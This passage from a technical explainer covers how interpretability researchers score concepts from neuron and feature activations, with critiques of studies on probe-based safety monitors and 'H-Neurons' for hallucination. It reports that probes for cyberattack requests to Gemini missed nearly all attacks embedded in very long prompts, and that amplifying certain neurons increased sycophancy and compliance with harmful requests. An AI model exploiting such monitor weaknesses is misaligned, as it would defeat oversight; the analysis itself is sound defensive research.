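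In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain and asks for advice, and only the number of milligrams changes between prompts. A score that only detected emotional vocabulary would be the same for every prompt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose increased to life-threatening levels.

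Using every coordinate makes particular sense in the residual stream, because its axes are arbitrary and rotating them does not change the dot product. A score that uses only ten coordinates, or treats positive and negative values differently, depends on the choice of axes.

Rectifying the activations (replacing negative values with zero) or taking their maximum over units makes the score no longer equivalent to a projection. Under a projection, the score of the average of two activation vectors is the average of their scores. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, −2) on one input and (−2, 2) on another. Summing the rectified activations gives each input a score of 2, as does taking the maximum, but the average of the two vectors is (0, 0), which scores 0 under both methods.

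| Rule | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | Average vector (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of rectified activations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the plain mean behaves like a projection. The other two rules give the average vector a score of zero, even though both inputs score well above zero. Rectifying changes nothing if a neuron's activation is never negative, as with a ReLU. But many current language models, including Llama, use functions that allow negative activations.

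A weighted sum of SAE features is a projection in feature space, but because the encoder contains a ReLU, it is not generally a projection of the SAE's input activation vector. A group of SAE features can therefore respond to combinations that no single direction in the model could isolate. It can also give zero for weak signals that a projection onto a single direction would detect.

### Pooling over tokens

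Let $s_t$ be the score of the group at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The simplest ways to get one score for the text are

$$S_{\text{last}} = s_T, \qquad S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t.$$

If the token score is a projection, averaging the activation vectors and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Scoring each token first also shows where in the text the score comes from, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) colours each token by its score. With other scoring rules, the order can matter. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors of false answers and applied the same small network either before or after pooling over tokens. With mean pooling, the order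 changed the AUROC by at most 0.002, but with max pooling, applying the network before pooling raised it by 0.007 to 0.057.

Text length affects the rules differently. Suppose the concept appears in five tokens that score 1 each, and every other token has a background score of 0.02. The same five tokens could be in a text of 50 tokens or 5,000.

| Rule | Short text with the concept | Long text with the concept | Long text without it |
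|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.9 | 104.9 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The sum mostly measures length, so the long text without the concept scores far above the short text with it. The sum is suitable for measuring the total amount of a concept in texts of similar length. The mean measures density, so it suits a concept that runs through a whole text, such as its language. A concept that is active on only five of 5,000 tokens barely changes the mean. A steady, moderate activation and one large spike can also have the same mean, as *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out.

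The maximum looks perfect here only because the background is constant. Real token scores vary, so a long text without the concept can reach a high maximum by chance.

A score read at the last token does not depend on length in such a simple way. Attention can carry information from earlier tokens to the last one, so the last token may hold a summary of the text. But the model carries forward what helps it predict the next token, which may not include the concept. The score also depends on what the last token is. For the Tylenol prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues always read the activations at the colon just before the assistant's reply, which makes the scores comparable across prompts.

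Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured the effect of prompt length on a large scale. They used only short prompts to train linear probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the long tests, they placed requests before, after or inside large amounts of computer code, and the harmless versions averaged over 900,000 tokens.

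One probe averaged its token scores. Another used the same training but replaced the plain average with the highest value of a moving average,

$$m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}, \qquad S = \max_t m_t,$$

so that a single high token counts for only half unless its neighbours are also high.

| | Mean over tokens | Maximum of a moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% |
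| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| False alarms on harmless conversations about security | 8.20% | 75.41% |

The two rules perform almost equally on short prompts but make opposite errors on long ones. These errors come partly from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose without using any long prompts. With a lower threshold for long texts, the mean would have caught more attacks, but texts with and without the concept would have had similar scores, as the table of invented scores shows.

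The last row of results shows another weakness of taking the maximum. Harmless conversations about security contain many alarming words, and one brief peak is enough to trigger the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that rely on a few prominent tokens as keyword detectors, and gives the example of a discussion of game strategy that most probes wrongly flagged as harmful.

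Intermediate rules try to keep brief signals without reacting to single tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens, and a softmax rule, which averages the token scores with larger weights for higher scores:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_r e^{s_r/\phi}}\; s_t.$$

A small $\phi$ brings the result close to the maximum, and a large $\phi$ brings it close to the mean. Attention pooling learns the token weights from labelled data. No fixed rule is best for every concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored text on companies' environmental, social and governance matters. The last token worked best for environmental matters, and the maximum worked best for social and governance matters.

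### Why the highest activations can be the most reliable

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that most tokens belonging to a concept carry little evidence of it, which makes averaging over tokens less attractive. They used images and texts in which people had marked the parts that belong to each concept, and scored each token by projecting its activation vector onto a direction for the concept. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images with the concept contained at least one token above that level.

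Goldberg and colleagues detected a concept by comparing its maximum activation over tokens with a threshold, which they varied. Performance was usually best when only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens where the concept was present exceeded the threshold. They call these tokens SuperActivators.

Such a strict threshold can work because only one token in a text has to exceed it. At the 98th percentile, 2% of unrelated tokens exceed the threshold by definition, so if tokens are independent, 87% of texts with 100 unrelated tokens would raise a false alarm. A much higher threshold removes most of these alarms. If only 10% of the concept's tokens exceed it, a passage with 30 of them still has a 96% chance of being detected, but a passage with three has only a 27% chance. The rule therefore suits concepts that occupy many tokens or produce at least one clear peak.

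In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, taking the maximum gave a higher F1 score than the other ways of pooling on all six main datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true examples that the detector finds, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. On the image set COCO, the maximum scored 0.83, the mean 0.67 and the last token 0.36. On the three text sets, the maximum scored between 0.45 and 0.70, the mean between 0.28 and 0.52, and the last token between 0.21 and 0.45. The thresholds came from separate validation data. A version that always used the top 10%, without tuning, beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

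Goldberg and colleagues trace the effect to attention. They consider an attention head that looks for a concept and writes more of the same concept into the residual stream. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$, the head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants for how strongly the head reads and writes the concept. A token with a high score attends more to other tokens with high scores, so it receives a larger increase.

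For example, if 98 tokens have a score of 0, one has a score of 1 and one has a score of 2, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores after one step are about 0.02, 1.08 and 2.36. The gap between the lower two values grows by 7%, and the gap between the upper two by 28%. Repeating this over several layers pulls the highest tokens away from the rest. With too many repetitions, all the high tokens attend to the same extreme token and their relative differences shrink again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this effect to dominate. Their analysis does not explain why some tokens start out higher than others.

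The finding is about tokens and does not show that the maximum is the right way to combine units. It also applies less clearly to SAE features, whose performance was similar whether the threshold included a small or a large share of the concept's tokens, perhaps because SAE training already pushes weak activations to zero. Weak activations of SAE features can still be misleading. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations were on text about nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones were on text about international conflict more broadly. Another feature, for the Space Shuttle, was weakly active on a mention of the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle.

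### Setting the threshold

With labelled examples of both kinds, one can choose the threshold that gives the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real prompts are harmless. Another approach needs only negative examples. It sets the threshold at a high quantile of their scores:

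$$\theta = Q_{1-\epsilon}\big(\{S(x) : x \text{ is a negative text}\}\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on negative texts, so about 1% of similar negative texts will exceed it. This method controls false alarms but doesn't measure misses. A score of pure noise would also have a false alarm rate of about 1%, but would catch only about 1% of the positive texts.

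The estimate depends on very few texts. Only two of 200 negative texts lie above the 99th percentile, and the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. The 1% also holds only for texts like those in the sample, and only for one comparison with the threshold per text. If a monitor makes a comparison at each of 200 tokens, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless texts will trigger it at least once. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 1%.

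### SEDATE, from neurons to a working monitor

In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) combine all these steps in a system that monitors language models for aggressive content and intervenes while they generate text. They tested it on seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Aya families.

They chose MLP neurons by the entropy rule, applied to one aggressive and one non-aggressive set of texts. With only two sets, the rule amounts to ranking neurons by how many times more often they are active on the aggressive texts. They repeated this in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, and kept the neurons that made the list in all seven languages. The score at each step of writing is the mean of the group's rectified activations:

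$$\alpha_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\max(a_i, 0).$$

The threshold is the 99th percentile of this score on held-out non-aggressive texts. When the score exceeds it, the system reduces the group's activations and adds a direction that points from aggressive towards non-aggressive text. If the score stays too high for too many steps in a row, the system replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

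The selection depends only on how often a neuron's activation is above zero, but the score averages the sizes of the activations without standardising them. A few neurons with large activations could therefore dominate the score, as unit A did in the example. The selection formula also lacks the minimum activation rate that Tang and colleagues used for languages, so it can select neurons that are almost never active.

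The system made the models' replies to harmful questions considerably safer, especially in models without safety training. The share of English replies that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe fell by 56 percentage points for the base version of Mistral and 51 for that of Llama, but only about 1 for the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. In a small study of 70 pairs of replies from the Llama base model, people judged the system's reply at least as safe as one produced with a safety prompt in 76% of cases, and at least as coherent in 66%.

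These results are weak evidence about the score itself because they measure the whole system, including the added direction and the refusals. Even a monitor that triggered far too often could make replies safer. The most direct evidence is the average score, which was roughly 0.04 to 0.10 higher on aggressive inputs than on non-aggressive ones in every model and language shown. For the base version of Mistral, the median score on aggressive English inputs was about 0.135. These averages do not show how much the two sets of scores overlap, and Basu and colleagues do not report an AUROC or the share of aggressive texts above the threshold.

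The system usually had little effect on harmless tasks. Results on mathematics, question answering and logical inference stayed within 0.23 points of the original models'. The two exceptions were a reading-comprehension test in 11 languages, where the base version of Mistral lost 1.9 points on average from a score already close to chance, and news summarising. In summarising, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell by 4.4 points for the instruction-trained Llama (from 24.7) and 5.2 for Aya (from 29.8). Basu and colleagues explain that articles describing violence or crime can activate the neurons even though the task is harmless. Summaries are also longer than most answers to questions, so the score has more chances to cross the threshold.

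The score may also partly track the source of a text. The 3,745 aggressive texts came from TechHazardQA, an existing dataset of harmful questions, whereas Basu and colleagues had a language model write the 4,577 non-aggressive ones, so the two sets may differ in style, format and subject as well as in aggression. The overlap between languages does not rule this out, because the texts in the other six languages were machine translations of the English ones and could carry the same differences.

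The results on harmless tasks are some evidence that the score does more than separate the dataset from a language model's writing. People wrote most of the passages in these tasks, so a score that did only that might have triggered often enough to change the answers. The score may still respond to harmful subjects in general, which would also fit its reaction to crime reports. Telling these explanations apart would require aggressive and non-aggressive texts from the same source and on the same subjects.

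## How much do extra units add when their activations are correlated?

Averaging many units helps because their errors partly cancel. If the units tend to be wrong on the same texts, their errors cancel much less, and a hundred units may be barely better than ten. How much they cancel depends on the noise correlation, the correlation between two units' activations among texts with the same label.

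The word "noise" comes from neuroscience, where a neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image. A language model's activations are the same each time it processes the same text, so here the noise is the variation between texts that share a label. For example, two cooking units might both be more active on long recipes than on short ones, and both wrongly activate on a chemistry lesson.

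The correlation over all texts differs from the correlation between the units' noise, because two units that follow the concept both rise on positive texts. If each unit separates two equally large classes by one standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is independent between units, their correlation over all texts is still 0.2.

### The variance of an average

Take $k$ units whose activations have standard deviation $\sigma$ within each class, with the same noise correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The variance of their mean adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

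$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If $\rho$ is positive, it levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$. The mean is then only as precise as the mean of a smaller number of independent units:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

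The separation of a score is the difference between its averages on positive and negative texts, measured in standard deviations. If every unit has separation $d$, their mean has separation $d\sqrt{k_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. If scores are normally distributed within each class, a separation of $D$ gives an AUROC of $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table assumes each unit has a separation of 1 and shows the AUROC in brackets.

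| Units | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (0.76) | 1.0 (0.76) | 1.0 (0.76) |
| 10 | 3.2 (0.99) | 2.3 (0.95) | 1.3 (0.83) |
| 100 | 10.0 (1.00) | 3.0 (0.98) | 1.4 (0.84) |
| 1,000 | 31.6 (1.00) | 3.1 (0.99) | 1.4 (0.84) |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand units are worth two independent ones, and ten units already come close to that.

A weaker unit can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one. Suppose the group is one unit with a separation of 1. Averaging it with a second unit that also has a separation of 1, but a noise correlation of 0.9 with the first, raises the separation to only 1.03. Averaging it instead with an uncorrelated unit that has a separation of 0.7 raises it to 1.20, even though this unit would rank lower if each were scored on its own.

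The observation comes from a study of monkeys by Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*. They wanted to explain why single neurons often detect small changes in what an animal sees about as well as a trained observer does, although the observer could presumably pool many neurons. They recorded pairs of neurons while showing the same stimulus repeatedly and found an average correlation of 0.12. Even a correlation this low caps the effective number of neurons at 1/0.12, or about 8, and a hundred neurons already reach 7.8. Shadlen and Newsome suggested in the same year that pooling more than about a hundred neurons would not improve accuracy.

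### Which correlations set a limit

That limit holds for a plain average but not for every way of combining neurons. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, considered a sum that adds half of the neurons and subtracts the other half. Noise common to all of them cancels, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}(1-\rho),$$

which shrinks to zero as the group grows and is smaller when the correlation is higher. If all units follow the concept equally well, this sum cancels the signal too. But if some follow it more closely than others, subtracting the weaker ones removes more noise than signal.

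Applied to two classes, their algebra gives the separation $D$ of the best weighted sum. Let $\bar d$ be the average separation of the units and $s_d^2$ the variance of those separations across the units:

$$D^2 = \frac{k\,s_d^2}{1-\rho} + \frac{k\,\bar d^{\,2}}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The second term is what a plain average achieves, and it levels off as units are added. The first keeps growing as long as the units differ in selectivity. Suppose 50 units have a separation of 1.5, another 50 have 0.5, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The plain average has a separation of 1.4, as in the table, but the best weighted sum reaches 7.2. This sum gives the stronger units a weight of about 1 and the weaker ones a weight of about −1. The weaker units are also more active on positive texts, but they get a negative weight because they are mainly useful for measuring the shared noise.

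The gain is this large only because every pair has exactly the same correlation, which makes the shared noise easy to subtract. Real correlations are less uniform. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) reviews many recordings in which neurons with similar preferences share more noise than others. This pattern limits how much extra neurons can add in simplified models where all neurons have the same response shape, but not necessarily when responses differ in size or shape, as they do in most brain areas.

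According to *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), only one pattern always imposes a limit: noise that changes the units in the same proportions as a change in the signal would. The paper calls it differential correlation. For two classes, it adds a covariance of $\varepsilon d_i d_j$ between units $i$ and $j$. If the best weighted sum had a separation of $D_0$ without this extra noise, it now has

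$$D^2 = \frac{D_0^2}{1+\varepsilon D_0^2} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Even very small correlations can severely limit how much extra units add. Take 10,000 units with otherwise independent noise, each with a separation of 0.2, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.04. The correlation between any two units is then about 0.0016, too small to notice in most datasets. This correlation reduces the group's separation from 20 to 4.9, and adding more units cannot raise it above 5.

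In a group score, such noise most likely comes from variation in the concept itself. Some texts labelled as fraud mention it only in passing, and some negative texts describe dishonest conduct that is almost fraud. All the fraud units rise and fall together across these texts, as they do between the two classes. No choice of weights can remove this variation without also removing the signal, so adding more units will not help, though better labels might.

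Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains run into such a limit. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of it in recordings of hundreds of neurons. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of roughly 18,000 to 21,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. They split the noise into perpendicular directions, each with its own variance $\lambda_i$. If $\delta$ is the vector of differences between the class averages and $\theta_i$ its angle to direction $i$, then

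$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The signal is hard to read where it lies along directions with a lot of noise. In the mice, it leaned towards those directions, but not enough to limit how far the separation could grow. For one mouse, the fitted curve implied that doubling the separation takes about 15 times as many neurons. The claim that the separation never stops growing extrapolates beyond the recorded neurons, although it held after correcting for the limited number of trials. The formula also applies to a language model's units, where the noisy directions might be topic, length or style.

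### The best weights

A weighted sum $w \cdot a$ has a squared separation of

$$D^2(w) = \frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so only their proportions matter. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero shows that $\Sigma w$ must be proportional to $\delta$. The best weights are therefore the inverse covariance times the difference in means:

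$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad D^2_{\mathrm{best}} = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Suppose unit A has a separation of 1, unit B has a separation of 0, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.8. Unit A could be the neuron described earlier that responds to both cooking and chemistry, and unit B the one that responds only to chemistry.

| Weights on A and B | Difference between classes | Standard deviation | Separation | AUROC |
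|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

Averaging in the useless unit cuts the separation almost in half, and subtracting it raises the separation by two thirds.

Weights that use only each unit's own mean and variance, like those of a standardised mean, would at best leave B out. Kohn and colleagues show a simulated population in which such a readout levels off as units are added while the best one keeps improving, so a plateau in a group score does not prove that the extra units carry no new information. The correction that Sofroniew and colleagues made to their emotion vectors partly approximates the best weights. The inverse covariance used in the best weights gives little weight to directions with high variance, and the correction gave none to the directions that varied most in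 neutral transcripts.

### When equal weights do better

Calculating the best weights requires inverting a covariance matrix, which a researcher has to estimate from labelled texts. The matrix has 5,050 separate entries for 100 units and 500,500 for 1,000 units. If there are fewer texts than units, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

With somewhat more texts than units, the inverse exists but is poor. If the noise is normal and $n$ texts are divided equally between the classes, a standard approximation for the separation on new texts is

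$$D_{\mathrm{new}} \approx D_{\mathrm{best}} \sqrt{\frac{1-k/n}{1+4k/(n D_{\mathrm{best}}^2)}}.$$

The numerator reflects the error in the estimated covariance, and the denominator reflects the error in the estimated means. The 100 units from the first table with a correlation of 0.1 are all alike, so equal weights are the true optimum and give a separation of 3.0. Learned weights give 2.9 with 2,000 texts and 1.9 with 200 texts. With 110 texts they give 0.8, which is worse than a single unit.

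When the best weights are far from equal, learning them helps with far fewer labelled texts. In the example where half the units have a separation of 1.5 and half have 0.5, weights learned from 200 texts would still give a separation of about 5.0, compared with 1.4 for the plain average. So equal weights work better when there are few labelled texts and the chosen units are about equally selective, as they may be after strict selection.

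A compromise is to add a constant to the diagonal of the estimated matrix, $w = (\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta$. Adding an L2 (squared-weight) penalty to a linear probe has a similar effect. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the plain difference in means, which ignores correlations but needs far less data. For units A and B with $\lambda = 1$, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.4 and the separation is 1.39, more than half of the possible gain.

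Learned weights also depend on correlations that may not hold in other texts. If A and B were uncorrelated in a new collection, the weights 1 and −0.8 would give a separation of 0.78, lower than using A alone. A cooking detector that subtracts a chemistry unit has this weakness if its weights are learned on textbooks and then used on restaurant reviews, where subtracting the chemistry unit no longer cancels anything.

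### Why an L1 probe can pick a different group each time

A sparse probe both selects the units and sets their weights, and its L1 penalty behaves badly when units are correlated. Suppose two units are almost identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty charges the same for every way of dividing that weight, as long as neither part is negative:

$$|1|+|0| = |0.5|+|0.5| = 1.$$

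With an L1 penalty, small differences in the training texts determine which of two correlated units gets the weight, and the other often gets exactly zero. An L2 penalty is $1^2+0^2=1$ when one unit has all the weight and $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ when the two share it equally, so minimizing it spreads the weight across both. Zou and Hastie described the problem with L1 in 2005 and proposed the elastic net, which combines the two penalties so that correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together.

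The arbitrary choice between units may not matter for detection, because either unit can be used to detect the concept, but it does matter once someone names the chosen units.

### The H-Neurons claim

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's MLP neurons predict whether it is about to hallucinate (state something plausible but false). They also claimed that these neurons cause a general tendency to go along with the user, and that they form during pre-training, before developers train the model to follow instructions.

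To collect clear cases, they first sampled ten answers from the model for each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining to answer. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then marked the tokens containing the answer, since words like "The answer is" contain no factual claim.

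Instead of raw activations, they used each neuron's contribution to the output of its layer. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token $t$ and writes to the residual stream along the vector $w_j$, and the whole MLP layer writes $h_t$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

A neuron with an activation of −0.5 and an output vector of length 2, in a layer whose total output has length 50, has a value of 0.02. This value isn't a true fraction of the information flow, although Gao and colleagues describe it as one. Two neurons that write equal and opposite vectors both get high values even though together they contribute nothing. The measure also discards the sign of the activation.

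For each response, they averaged this measure over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. The selection therefore favours groups of neurons that can be suppressed with little loss of TriviaQA performance.

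The probes were tested on one new response per question, half of them true and half false, and compared with probes on the same number of random neurons. Across six models and three sets of real questions, the H-Neuron probes classified 63% to 84% of responses correctly, 7 to 20 percentage points more than the random-neuron probes. Two of the three question sets, NQ-Open (web searches) and BioASQ (biomedicine), were not used in training.

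On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, accuracy was 72% to 97% in five of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, below both chance and the 51% that random neurons reached. On TriviaQA, where guessing gives 50%, random neurons reached 56% to 68%, which suggests that some of the signal is spread widely through the network.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The trend was uneven, and in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the rate of abandoning correct answers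 rose and then fell. They do not report scaling random neurons for comparison, so part of the change might come from disturbing any group of neurons of that size.

The same probes, applied to the models before instruction training, had an AUROC above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. The weights of the H-Neurons also changed less during instruction training than those of most other neurons. This is reasonable evidence that the signal exists before instruction training, but it does not show that these neurons are the only ones that carry it.

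### A five-test audit

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and added five tests of whether the selected neurons are special. They trained a separate probe for each set of questions, kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights, and fixed the strength of the penalty in advance. They selected 2 to 10 neurons per probe, whereas the share that Gao and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 4B works out to about 35 neurons.

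The probe still detected hallucinations, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and slightly lower figures in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues conclude that they exceeded the original results on the first two datasets, but they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity. Their labels also differ from the original's because they counted refusals as wrong answers. A question that the model refused ten times would therefore count as a hallucination, so the probe may partly detect refusals.

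Three of the tests examine the group within a single set of questions. The first finds each selected neuron's highest correlation with any neuron outside the group. The second refits the probe on five bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the training data. It measures how much the selected groups overlap using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. The third trains a probe with an L2 penalty and checks how many of the selected neurons are among that probe's highest-weighted neurons.

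| Test on Gemma 3 4B | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons correlated above 0.7 with one outside the group | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between bootstrap groups | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also at the top under L2 | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner that the probe left out. Cavus and colleagues computed these correlations over true and false responses together, so some of the correlation could come from both neurons following the label. On TriviaQA, the label can't explain much of the correlation. If their noise were independent, two neurons would each need an AUROC of about 0.98 to reach a correlation of 0.7 through the label alone, and the entire TriviaQA probe reached only 0.81. The label may explain more on BioASQ, where the probe was far more accurate. It would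 also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner. If most do, the result is more about the whole network than about H-Neurons, though the selected neurons would be just as replaceable.

The bootstrap groups overlap more than their Jaccard indices may suggest. If two groups are the same size, an index of 0.47 means they share about 64% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Some turnover is normal even without correlated units, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the training examples.

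The L1 probe can choose good neurons and still overlap little with the L2 probe. Suppose ten near-copies of one neuron should get a total weight of 1, and an unrelated, weaker neuron should get 0.3. The L2 penalty gives each copy about 0.1, so all ten rank below the weaker neuron, while the L1 probe may put the full weight on one copy. The low overlap is therefore expected if the selected neurons came from correlated clusters, which would also fit the high correlations.

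Another of the five tests compares the neuron groups from different question sets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ groups shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three neurons from the TriviaQA group also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ group. Four shared neurons are far more than the 0.0002 expected if both groups were random draws from 348,160 neurons. But this is a weak baseline, because neurons that respond to answering questions in general could also recur.

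The probes transferred better than the neurons. The NQ-Open probe separated true from false BioASQ responses with an AUROC of 0.81, although the two groups of neurons do not overlap. The algebra predicts this when many correlated neurons carry the same signal. But the thresholds did not transfer. At its original threshold, the same probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false responses) of only 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

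### Do the selected neurons matter more than random ones?

The last of the five tests suppresses the selected neurons and compares the effect with that of suppressing random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-Neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
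| H-Neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

The paper concludes that suppressing H-Neurons has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce, but its figures do not support the claim about random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point. On BioASQ, suppressing H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, twice as large a change.

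The significance test leaves the question open because it compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one and omits the random neurons. The test, McNemar's, compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. It gave p < 0.001 for TriviaQA and p = 0.026 for BioASQ. These p-values may be too small. A 0.9-point change is a net difference of only four or five questions in 500, which could hardly give p = 0.026 in a single run, so the test probably pooled the five runs. The runs also seem to have reused the same questions, because accuracy varied between them by less than a percentage point, whereas five separate samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about two. Pooling them would therefore count each question several times.

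It is also odd that suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy. If they cause hallucinations, suppressing them should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it, unless the model starts to refuse questions it would have answered correctly. Doubling the same neurons also lowered accuracy in both models. A small loss in both directions could mean that the model works slightly worse when anything disturbs it, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for general damage. They also did not repeat the original experiments on false premises, misleading prompts, doubting users and harmful requests, so their results neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about compliance.

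They propose a stricter control for future work, which would draw the comparison neurons from those most correlated with the H-Neurons. If suppressing these comparison neurons changed the model's answers just as much, the effect would be shared by the whole cluster rather than specific to the neurons that the L1 probe selected.

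## Why does one concept spread over several sparse-autoencoder features?

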